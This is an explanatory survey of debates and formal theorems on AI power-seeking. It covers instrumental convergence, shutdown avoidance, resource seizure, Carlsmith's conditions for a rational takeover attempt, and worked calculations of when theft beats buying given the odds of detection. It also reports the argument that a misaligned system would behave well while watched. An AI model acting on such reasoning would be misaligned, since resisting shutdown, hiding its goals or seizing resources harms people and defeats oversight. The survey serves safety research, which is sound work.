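# Would an advanced AI agent understand other agents, and would it seek to dominate them?

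## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Since at least 2008, researchers have disagreed about how an AGI would treat people and other AIs. The debate involves two linked questions. The first is whether a capable AI would understand other minds and take them into account. The second is whether it would have reason to seize control from them or to cooperate. Much of the literature concerns superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

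Suppose an AGI runs a company's logistics. It routes trucks, orders stock and assigns warehouse shifts, and its plans would improve if it had twice the computing power. It can buy the extra capacity from a cloud provider, ask the managers to hand over servers that another department uses, or seize the capacity by breaking into someone else's machines.

Such a system is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions for the outcomes it expects from them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied much the same definition to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, because all of them face the same pressures once they pursue a goal. Saying that an agent "wants" computing power need not imply that it feels anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason, noting in *The Superintelligent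 Will* (2012) that most people have good grounds to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake. If training went as the company hoped, the logistics system's final goal is for parcels to arrive on time at low cost. Computing power and the money to buy it are instrumental goals, which the agent pursues because they help with something else.

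If training instead left the system valuing the number of parcels that its database lists as delivered, the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers or people at large want. A less obvious case is an agent with exactly the delivery goal that the company specified but no concern for other firms' property. Its owner might notice nothing wrong until computing power ran short. Misalignment does not determine which route the agent takes, however, because even an agent with a very odd goal may find that buying what it needs is the easiest way to pursue that goal.

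### Understanding other minds and caring about them

Calling an agent "socially aware" can mean that it has an accurate picture of other minds. A logistics system might know that the warehouse manager dreads the holiday rush and doesn't quite trust its forecasts. The phrase can also mean that the agent reasons strategically about how others will respond. The system might predict that the manager will refuse a request for servers today but approve it after a bad week, unless she has seen that pattern before and expects it. Finally, it can mean that the agent cares about others, so that the manager's refusal counts against a plan even when she can't enforce it.

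Social awareness consists of understanding and strategic reasoning, and it includes an accurate sense of one's own standing with others. Social motivation is separate and means valuing other agents' welfare, approval or consent for its own sake.

Social awareness can serve cooperation or manipulation because both depend on the same knowledge. An agent that knows what the manager fears can offer her an honest bargain, such as more computing power now in return for a firm delivery schedule in December. It can also invent an alarming forecast to frighten her into agreeing. Being able to predict the other party helps with every method that *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists for how a system might obtain resources that others hold: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

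Decision theorists usually model a choice like the logistics agent's by expected utility, the sum of the values the agent places on each possible outcome, weighted by their probabilities. An example with invented numbers shows where awareness and motivation enter. Suppose the extra computing power is worth 10 to the agent. Buying it costs 3, which leaves 7. Seizing it costs nothing if nobody notices, but if a security team catches the intrusion and shuts the agent down, the agent gains nothing and loses 30. If the probability of detection is p, seizing has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p. This is 8 when p = 0.05, so seizing is better than buying, but it falls to 6 when p = 0.10, so buying is better.

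Social awareness changes the agent's estimate of p. An agent that learns that the security team is alert will turn to buying, and one that learns when the team goes home may turn to theft. Social motivation changes the values. If the agent counts the harm to the servers' owner as a loss of 4, theft yields at most 6, even when detection is impossible. Buying yields 7, so nothing the agent learns about the security team can make theft the better plan. But if buying cost 5 instead of 3, it would yield only 5, and undetected theft would be better again unless the agent gave more weight to the harm.

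Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A capable agent that works among people would likely have social awareness, because people are a large part of what it has to predict. But Bostrom also points out that information that will never affect a decision has no instrumental value, and that an agent with reliable advisers may need little knowledge of its own. An agent would therefore have most reason to study the people whose responses could change its results.

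No comparable argument shows that an advanced AI would have social motives. Bostrom contrasts an AI with an imagined alien from a social species. Evolution might well have given the alien in-group loyalty, resentment of free-riders and some concern for its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Tests of how well current models understand other minds therefore measure the models' awareness but not their motivation.

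The two can still affect each other. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good deals because partners doubt it will keep its side. It might then adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro's lecture describes a harsher variant, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. In it, an agent adds to its goals a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and reveals this desire to deter attack. In both cases, awareness of other agents gives the agent a reason to acquire a new motive, which may be friendly or vengeful.

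### What it would mean to seek domination

Domination is lasting control over other agents that leaves them unable to resist or refuse. An agent might seek it as a final goal, because it values being in charge. Nothing in the logistics case suggests such a goal. Bostrom attributes much of humans' accumulation of resources to social concerns such as status, mates and influence, which an AI need not share. Some writers nevertheless think an AI could develop similar desires. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page on the motives of superintelligence, allows that an AI might come to value growing larger or smarter for its own sake. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, separates arguments based on instrumental reasoning from arguments that natural selection among AI systems would make them selfish and dominant.

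More often, the worry is that an agent would dominate others as a means to its goals. The managers can switch the logistics agent off, cut its budget or retrain it, and each would reduce the number of parcels it expects to deliver in the way it now values. Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. It cannot win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. Domination of this kind depends on circumstances, because a robot that could secure its future games more easily, for instance by agreement, would have less reason to use violence.

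Domination can also be a by-product of growth. The logistics agent might do its job so well that suppliers hand over their routing, rival systems close, and after some years a whole region cannot stock its shops without it. Nobody could then refuse its terms, although it never set out to control anyone. The usual word "takeover" means an attempt by one or more AIs to dominate humanity, so it does not fit this case. In Bostrom's extreme version, a superintelligence without rivals sends out self-replicating probes to gather matter and energy for whatever goal it has, and people lose out because they are in the way or are made of usable material.

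These differences affect what would count as evidence. A desire to dominate for its own sake would have to come from training or selection, so the relevant evidence is what those processes instil. Domination as a means depends on whether control serves the agent's goals better than the alternatives. Domination as a by-product depends largely on how much control people hand over and whether they can take it back, and an agent's good intentions might not prevent it.

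Gaining power also differs from taking it away from others. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. An agent can gain it by paying for a new data centre, which may leave its neighbours with no less power, or by breaking into their servers, which gives it power at their expense. Omohundro mentions both kinds of gain. His systems would have reason to develop solar and fusion energy, and also to reach resources first so that others could not use them. Some gains in power necessarily reduce someone else's. If the logistics agent becomes able to resist a shutdown, its managers lose the ability to shut it down, even if it takes nothing else from them.

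A tendency to seek power is only one step towards the conclusion that AI would disempower people. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) sets out two other claims the argument needs. The first is that developers would find it hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that training had removed the tendency. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power would be dangerous to humanity, because it would succeed in disempowering people, because its final goals would be ruinous once achieved, or because its best means to power would include killing or enslaving people. Theorems about power address only the first step, the tendency itself. Tarsney partly defends that step and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

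### How the dispute began

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In a lecture the same year, he summarized his reasoning that a system with goals will see that improving itself now helps it at every later date. Before it changes anything, it will want to know exactly what its goals are, so that the change does not damage them.

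An advanced AI agent will also want to remove inconsistencies that waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. According to Omohundro, an agent that removes all such faults will end up maximising expected utility. It will protect its goals and itself, and acquire space, time, matter and energy, with no built-in concern about whom it hurts. Bostrom doubted part of this, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them.

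Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals an AI will probably have or how hard it would be to instil good ones. It also does not require moral scepticism. Bostrom argued that even if a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, a system could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever else that kind of rationality involves.

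Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He named self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He thought that if an agent may face other powerful agents, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for pursuing these things in ways that nobody yet fully understood. Later retellings sometimes drop this qualification.

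The objection that an intelligent agent would see the benefits of cooperation came almost at once. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, recalls telling Omohundro in 2008 that any intelligence with enough foresight will realise that it can disregard others only briefly before they retaliate, and citing human beings as proof. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman responded in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is too strong for others to threaten. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox argued that high intelligence guarantees neither instrumental benevolence, which depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, nor axiomatic benevolence, which is part of the agent's basic values.

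Waser's human example is weaker than it looks, because people have moral feelings as well as foresight, and the example doesn't show which of the two restrains them. He nearly concedes this in his 2014 paper, which credits the moral sense, rather than rationality, with holding people in check and proposes building something like it into machines. He still argues that many diverse agents outperform a single immense one, so being sociable is eventually the better strategy even for an AI that nobody can threaten. But he accepts that a badly designed system could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

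Other critics challenged the orthogonality thesis. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as existing in a "mathematical vacuum". He thought a superintelligence built to calculate digits of pi would very likely end up with some less idiotic goal once it was connected to the real world. A forum post, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, accepts the thesis as a logical possibility but rejects it as a forecast for descendants of today's language models, which it argues will carry the deep structure of human values. Both objections concern what is likely, and both are compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Whether they are correct depends on how training shapes goals, which abstract argument cannot establish.

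The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Omohundro recommended giving AIs cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement. Bostrom accepted that circumstances might make promoting human welfare the best plan even for an agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi. But he feared that once the agent expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating with it, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn". The camps disagree largely about whether an AI without social motivation would ever reach a position where other agents' responses no longer mattered to it, and whether developers can give it that motivation before then.

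Evidence on these questions comes from mathematical proofs, analysis of incentives and practical obstacles, bargaining theory, evolution and history, controlled tests of current AI models, and the behavior of agents already in use. No single source settles them. Proofs and theoretical models hold only for the goals and options they assume, and humans, animals and current AIs may differ from a future AGI in what they value and in how much they could do without being stopped or punished.

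## Formal results on whether goals lead to power-seeking

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, without mathematical proofs. Since 2016, several researchers have tried to prove that most goals would lead an agent to gather resources or resist shutdown. Such a proof requires an exact description of the agent, its options and its goals. Critics mostly object that these descriptions leave out what a real AI acquires through training.

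### An agent that draws resources from regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, each of which is always in one of a finite number of states. At every time step, an agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and extra resources can add to the available actions but never remove any. The agent's utility function sums the values of the regions' final states, and the agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest total.

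Suppose people live in one region and the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens there. The agent has no wish to harm anyone. But the region is useful to it if it can get more resources out than it puts in, as with solar panels that eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if these resources would allow a better plan elsewhere than any the agent could carry out without them, every optimal plan extracts them.

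This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the most that the region's state can change the agent's utility. If the extra resources would raise utility elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal plan involves taking them. For example, if a town's fate can change a logistics agent's utility by at most 4 units, the agent would clear the town for a depot that raises its utility elsewhere by 10.

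In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip another bit from 0 to 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If the human region has no weight, the agent burns all the bits there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere. If the human region has some weight, the agent still rearranges it, flipping 0s to 1s or burning bits until at most one 0 remains. It will even burn a 1 there if it can use the energy to create a 1 in a region with more weight.

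In this model, an agent that could profit from the region where people live leaves it alone only if it values the region's state. Even valuing that state is not enough to protect the people, because they are unlikely to want the arrangement the agent values most.

The model is also a test of Waser's claim that cooperation is useful for almost any goal. The agent trades with people when trade is the easiest way to get their resources, but it stops once force would yield more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also disagree with the suggestion that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because space holds so much more energy. They argue that the agent would take the resources of both unless stripping Earth used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, since a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds perhaps 100 million joules in living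 matter.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The agent knows what every plan will lead to, and it exists outside the universe it acts on, so it neither decays nor depends on anyone for repairs. Other agents appear only as features of a region whose responses it can predict, so it can treat human resistance only as a known drawback of a plan. The authors acknowledged most of this and thought the model showed what a less perfect optimiser would do if it could work out how.

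### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed what follows if an agent is indifferent to people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals favour power. Their agent moves through a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. The process has a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A policy picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the largest expected total of discounted rewards.

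Turner and colleagues measure power, here the ability to achieve a range of goals, by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the agent's state s, V*(s, γ) is the total reward it can expect from s under an optimal policy, and E is the average over randomly drawn reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

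Suppose the logistics agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle permanently at depot A or depot B. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can't leave the off state, so that state's POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent stays on, it can pick the better of the two depots, so the POWER of the on state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

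The figures depend on how the reward functions are drawn, however. If every reward function gave reward only for being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a claim that holds for any starting rewards, and found one by permuting the rewards (swapping them among states). For example, rewards of 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to off, A and B in six ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will end up in the state with the reward of 5. That state is off in two of the assignments and A or B in the other four, so four of the six favour staying on.

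The general proof pairs each reward function that makes off the best end state with one that makes staying on better, by swapping the rewards of off and depot A. No two functions share a partner, so for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour staying on as favour off. This is what "most" means in the theorem. Depot B adds cases in which staying on is better, and these have no counterparts that favour off. The pairing works whenever the end states on one branch include a relabelled copy of those on the other.

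In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single final screen, while surviving leads to thousands of possible end states. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's actual score. In a small example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the lower bound on the share of permutations that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once in Pac-Man.

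An agent does not always do best by going where its power is greatest, so the theorem isn't true merely by definition. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one path keeps three end states open and the other keeps only two of the same three. The first path leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The paper's results apply to agents that follow optimal policies and see their whole environment, but trained systems rarely do either. The paper says that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and it leaves open when power-seeking would disempower other agents. It only conjectures that agents with γ close to 1 would gather resources at others' expense.

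### Power as a wider choice of prospects

Tarsney wanted a result that did not rely on rewards arriving step by step. He used decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance settles some events, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent's utility function can rank these outcomes in any way. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, so it fixes a probability for every outcome. Tarsney calls these probabilities, taken together, a lottery. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and the agent has more power when that set is larger.

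Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, subject to only three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must leave the probability of the draw unchanged, so that no outcome gets special treatment. Every region of possible utility functions must have some chance of selection. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, because such an agent would have no goals. A "random agent" maximises the expected value of a utility function drawn this way and chooses at random when options tie.

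Tarsney then compares two positions, X and Y, under four notions of a "larger" set. His first four propositions give the results.

| Notion of power | X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | X offers every lottery that Y offers and at least one more | Is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set, so X allows a small shift of probability in any direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
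| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | Inclusion holds after swapping the labels of some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | Interiority holds after swapping labels | Is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |

Inclusion matters because extra lotteries cannot make the agent's best option worse, and for some utility functions they make it better. Interiority gives certainty because the agent can always take its favourite lottery from Y and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

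With permuted inclusion, the extra options may not make an agent more likely to choose the action that offers them. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped, the first of these matches the probabilities from going up, so going down offers one extra option. But an agent goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down whenever it prefers 2 to 1. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to go up or down.

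These notions cover several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent faces a single lottery, which it could usually have had by surviving and doing nothing, so survival keeps at least as many options open. Free information also keeps options open, since an agent that learns something can still act as though it hadn't. The results also imply that an agent choosing between positions ranked by interiority will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the better one.

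Few real choices have this structure, however. If the logistics agent breaks into another firm's servers, it gains computing power but loses the chance to be a trusted customer, so neither position includes all the options of the other. Proposition 5 shows that, without knowing more about the agents' goals, one cannot give every position a power score such that agents will usually go where the score is higher.

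The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with three outcomes. Position A lets the agent remove one outcome of its choice, leaving a probability of 1/2 on each of the others. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, leaving 1/5 on each of the others. Good outcomes have utility 1 and bad ones have utility 0. An agent with two good outcomes and one bad one prefers A, because it can remove the bad outcome and expect 1, while in B it can expect only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent with only one good outcome prefers B, because it can expect 3/5 there but only 1/2 in A.

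If almost all the agents in a population are easy to please, they will nearly always choose A, and if almost all are hard to please, they will nearly always choose B. Both populations satisfy Tarsney's three conditions as long as they include a few agents of other kinds. No single ranking of A and B therefore works for both populations, and ranking them equal works for neither. Agents that want to avoid a few disasters need a different kind of power from agents that want a few rare successes.

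The problem matters less when the agent could gain enough power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so it suits both the agent that fears one outcome and the agent that wants only one. No expected utility maximiser can do better in any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 as things stand, 0.99 with near-absolute power, and 0 after a failed attempt to get it. Trying raises its expected utility if the chance of failure is below about 49%. If success would bring only 0.55, the chance of failure must be below about 9%.

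Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of dominating the world than about one among many. When rivals are strong, even the most powerful agent can hope for only modest gains, and seeking them is risky and rules out other attractive options. Its choices then depend on details of its goals that the theorems do not specify. Even an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power might decline it if its prospects were already very good or the attempt required too great a sacrifice.

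Power in Tarsney's sense also need not come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that each would accept any topping another proposed. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one friend could have the power to get a topping only if the others lacked the power to block it. People would not defer to a machine about everything, so some conflict over power seems likely, but none of the five propositions measures how much.

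### From useful to pursued

These theorems concern what would serve an agent's goals, but Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs much more. He splits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. He says AI would threaten humanity's future only if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also holds, the even stronger claim that such agents would pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

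Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and won't give these up for a large gain. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power may still not wipe out its competitors, because it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of their people.

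The best reply is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about Δ. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because his scruples outweigh what the money could do for him. An agent with weaker scruples, or one that stood to gain far more, would rob it. The theorem shows that a modest concern for people may not be enough to restrain an AI when the possible gain is enormous, though it doesn't settle how strong an AI's scruples would be. Thorstad accepts the logic but asks why anyone should expect concern that weak. He points out that an AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

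Some writers expect severe misalignment because developers cannot specify human values exactly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best language model available. It refused and gave the moral reasons one would hope for. He takes this as a sign that advanced systems won't read their instructions so crudely.

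A good answer in conversation shows that a model understands what people want, but an agent with bad goals could give the same answer. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argued that a system with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would receive high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals. It might seek power more openly once it noticed that training was over. Their argument is a reason not to treat good behaviour in training as conclusive evidence of good goals, but it includes no estimate of how often training produces such a system.

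Thorstad also makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem, one of which he calls "premise shifting". He argues that if an agent is already trying to disempower people, its reluctance to be switched off matters, because it is a reason to doubt that they could stop the agent that way. But this reluctance does not show that the agent would try to disempower them. In the theorem's sense, having more power means only being better placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to save the whales.

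Defenders can grant this and cite Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorem is about taking resources. Thorstad leaves discussion of that theorem to a longer version of his paper. Defenders can also argue that resisting shutdown takes power from people directly. Both points need further assumptions about how much the agent wants and how much it could take to show that the result would be catastrophic.

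His next objection is a thought experiment in which designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland contained enough states, Turner and colleagues' argument would imply that agents tend to go there and stay, so the danger would be easy to fix. But a sensible agent might see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and value them alike. In that case we can infer little from the number of states about where agents will go, and the same applies to ordinary shutdown.

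The best reply for defenders of the theorem is to accept that some states are alike and change what they count. An agent whose goal concerns parcels, paperclips or digits of pi will value different arrangements of the outside world differently, but it will be indifferent between different ways of counting sheep. If defenders count only the differences that matter to goals like these, Dreamland becomes a single option among many again. However, this reply requires a judgement about which goals an AI is likely to have, and the theorem cannot provide one.

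Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert", meaning that facts about them do not move an agent to act. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning would not need luck to end up with values that favour shutdown over disaster.

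Thorstad is right that a count of permutations is not a probability, and Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Defenders reply that the result holds under weaker assumptions than random goals and perfect optimisation. Turner and Tadepalli showed that a tendency towards power can arise in any decision-making process that is "retargetable". Roughly, this means that swapping the outcomes the process aims for changes its choices, and that more of these swaps direct it towards the larger set of options than towards the smaller. Such a process need not find optimal policies, but its actual targets still depend on how people train it.

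Before Tarsney's paper appeared, J. Dmitri Gallow warned in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and the claim that agents would want it becomes uninteresting. Tarsney quotes this remark, which concerned a slightly different notion of power, and considers whether it applies to his own. He admits that his first two propositions are elementary but argues that they still have content, because they imply that agents would make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

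Gallow also drew desires at random and found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found a bias towards keeping options open, but argued that disempowering humans might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Defenders of the power-seeking argument can answer that an agent with no interest in people loses nothing it values when those options close. That answer requires knowing something about the agent's desires, which the random draw was supposed to make unnecessary. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

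### What randomly drawn goals can tell us about trained agents

Training selects goals by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, so it ought to rule out most of the reward functions Turner and colleagues counted. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether enough remain for the counting argument to work.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which is the set of goals under which everything the agent did in training would have been optimal. For instance, an agent playing the video game CoinRun learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

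The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where carrying on never leads back to any state it saw in training. Training gave no rewards in these new states, so a goal that fits the training record still fits it after their rewards are swapped. If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, its reward must exceed the reward for any state the agent could visit repeatedly, because the agent enters the shutdown state only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those repeatable states therefore makes carrying on the better choice.

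If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. The share can grow as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, because more states then qualify.

This result answers part of Thorstad's objection, since the permutations are now goals that fit the training record equally well. But it also relies on the assumption that training is equally likely to pick any of these goals, which implies that what an agent learns has no bearing on situations it has not yet seen. That is hard to believe of systems that people build because they generalise. If the logistics agent learned to respect its managers' decisions about schedules and budgets, it might also respect a decision to switch it off, or the lesson might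 fail to carry over, as in the coin example.

Krakovna and Kramar list their other assumptions, including that rewards are never negative. If the agent received a negative reward for every step it stayed on, it could have good reason to shut down.

Developers can also train against power-seeking directly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith expects agents that plan strategically for problematic goals to have incentives to seek power by default. But he takes seriously the possibility that it is not very hard to train them not to seek power across a wide enough range of situations. He notes that humans evolved without any such training. Tarsney says his argument does not show that the goals of real AIs will resemble a random draw.

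A random draw of goals is best read as describing what we don't know. If we know nothing from an agent's training about how it values some set of outcomes, the theorems show that a preference for keeping options open needs no special explanation such as malice or an instinct for dominance. The random draw matters less as we better understand what training has instilled. For example, if we knew that an agent gave great weight to human consent, we would learn little about it from counting permutations.

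Tarsney's results are strongest when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power, and training probably provides the least evidence about that situation. Developers can show an agent millions of examples involving parcels, budgets and angry managers, but they cannot safely give it a real chance at near-absolute power to see what it does. Simulations help only if the agent behaves in them as it would in reality. Whether an agent would take such a chance depends on how its values extend beyond the cases it learned from, which the theorems have to assume.

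## When an attempt at takeover would be worth it to the agent

Theorems about power can show that control would help with many goals, but an agent deciding whether to seize control has to compare that plan with its other options. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that most people would never devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The money is equally useful in both cases, but starting the company requires people to give up far more and is much less likely to succeed.

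Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, turned this comparison into a list of conditions for a rational takeover attempt. Some concern how the agent plans and what it cares about. The rest concern whether takeover is better, by the agent's own standards, than the best plan open to it that involves no takeover (its "best benign alternative"). The same analysis applies to smaller steps, such as resisting shutdown.

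### What the agent needs before the choice arises

An agent can't choose takeover unless it can search for plans, compare them and carry one out. It must also use this ability to decide what to do. A language model, for example, might be able to produce a good plan without choosing its own words based on their consequences. The agent must then stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops.

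The agent must also think of a takeover plan. Someone who wants a coffee doesn't think of conquering the world to get it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this with a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, although he would make a good profit and feel no guilt. If both became better at thinking of plans, the sociopath might rob the neighbour, but the coffee drinker would still be harmless.

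In 2021, Carlsmith considered whether training could produce an AI that pursues a bad goal but ignores plans for gaining power. His example was a system that manages an electrical grid and schemes to send all the electricity to one town. He thought this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would know enough to see that gaining power would help it and would have to keep ignoring this.

A takeover is also worth attempting only if the agent cares, at least in part, about outcomes in the world, and cares about them far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and the power to be useful. Suppose the logistics agent cares only about this quarter's deliveries, and seizing control would take a year. The power would come too late to help with those deliveries, so the attempt wouldn't be worth it however likely it was to succeed. A short time horizon protects less as AIs get faster, since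 a takeover that takes a week would fit inside the quarter. It also does little to prevent smaller thefts, because breaking into another firm's servers might take an afternoon.

Carlsmith expects most of these conditions to hold, because companies want AIs that can run a business or carry out an experiment, and such work requires planning, persistence and a concern for results. He added in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) that existing AI agents already met many of them. He is less sure about the time horizon. Growing a company over five years takes some patience, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the whole future.

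An AI might still come to care about the distant future by accident, for instance if it took "harmlessness" to mean preventing harm, however far in the future. In a reply to the 2024 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that developers will train AIs to care about the law, ordinary ethics and human safety, and that these concerns have no fixed end date. If he is right, AIs are more likely to have long-term goals, but the same training would also give them reasons not to take over.

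### Five incentives and a threshold

If all these conditions hold, Carlsmith's framework leaves five factors that determine whether takeover is worth attempting:

- Satisfaction without takeover is how much the agent values its best benign alternative.
- Ambition is how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
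- Probability of success is its own estimate of the chance that its best takeover plan would work.
- Aversion to failure is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

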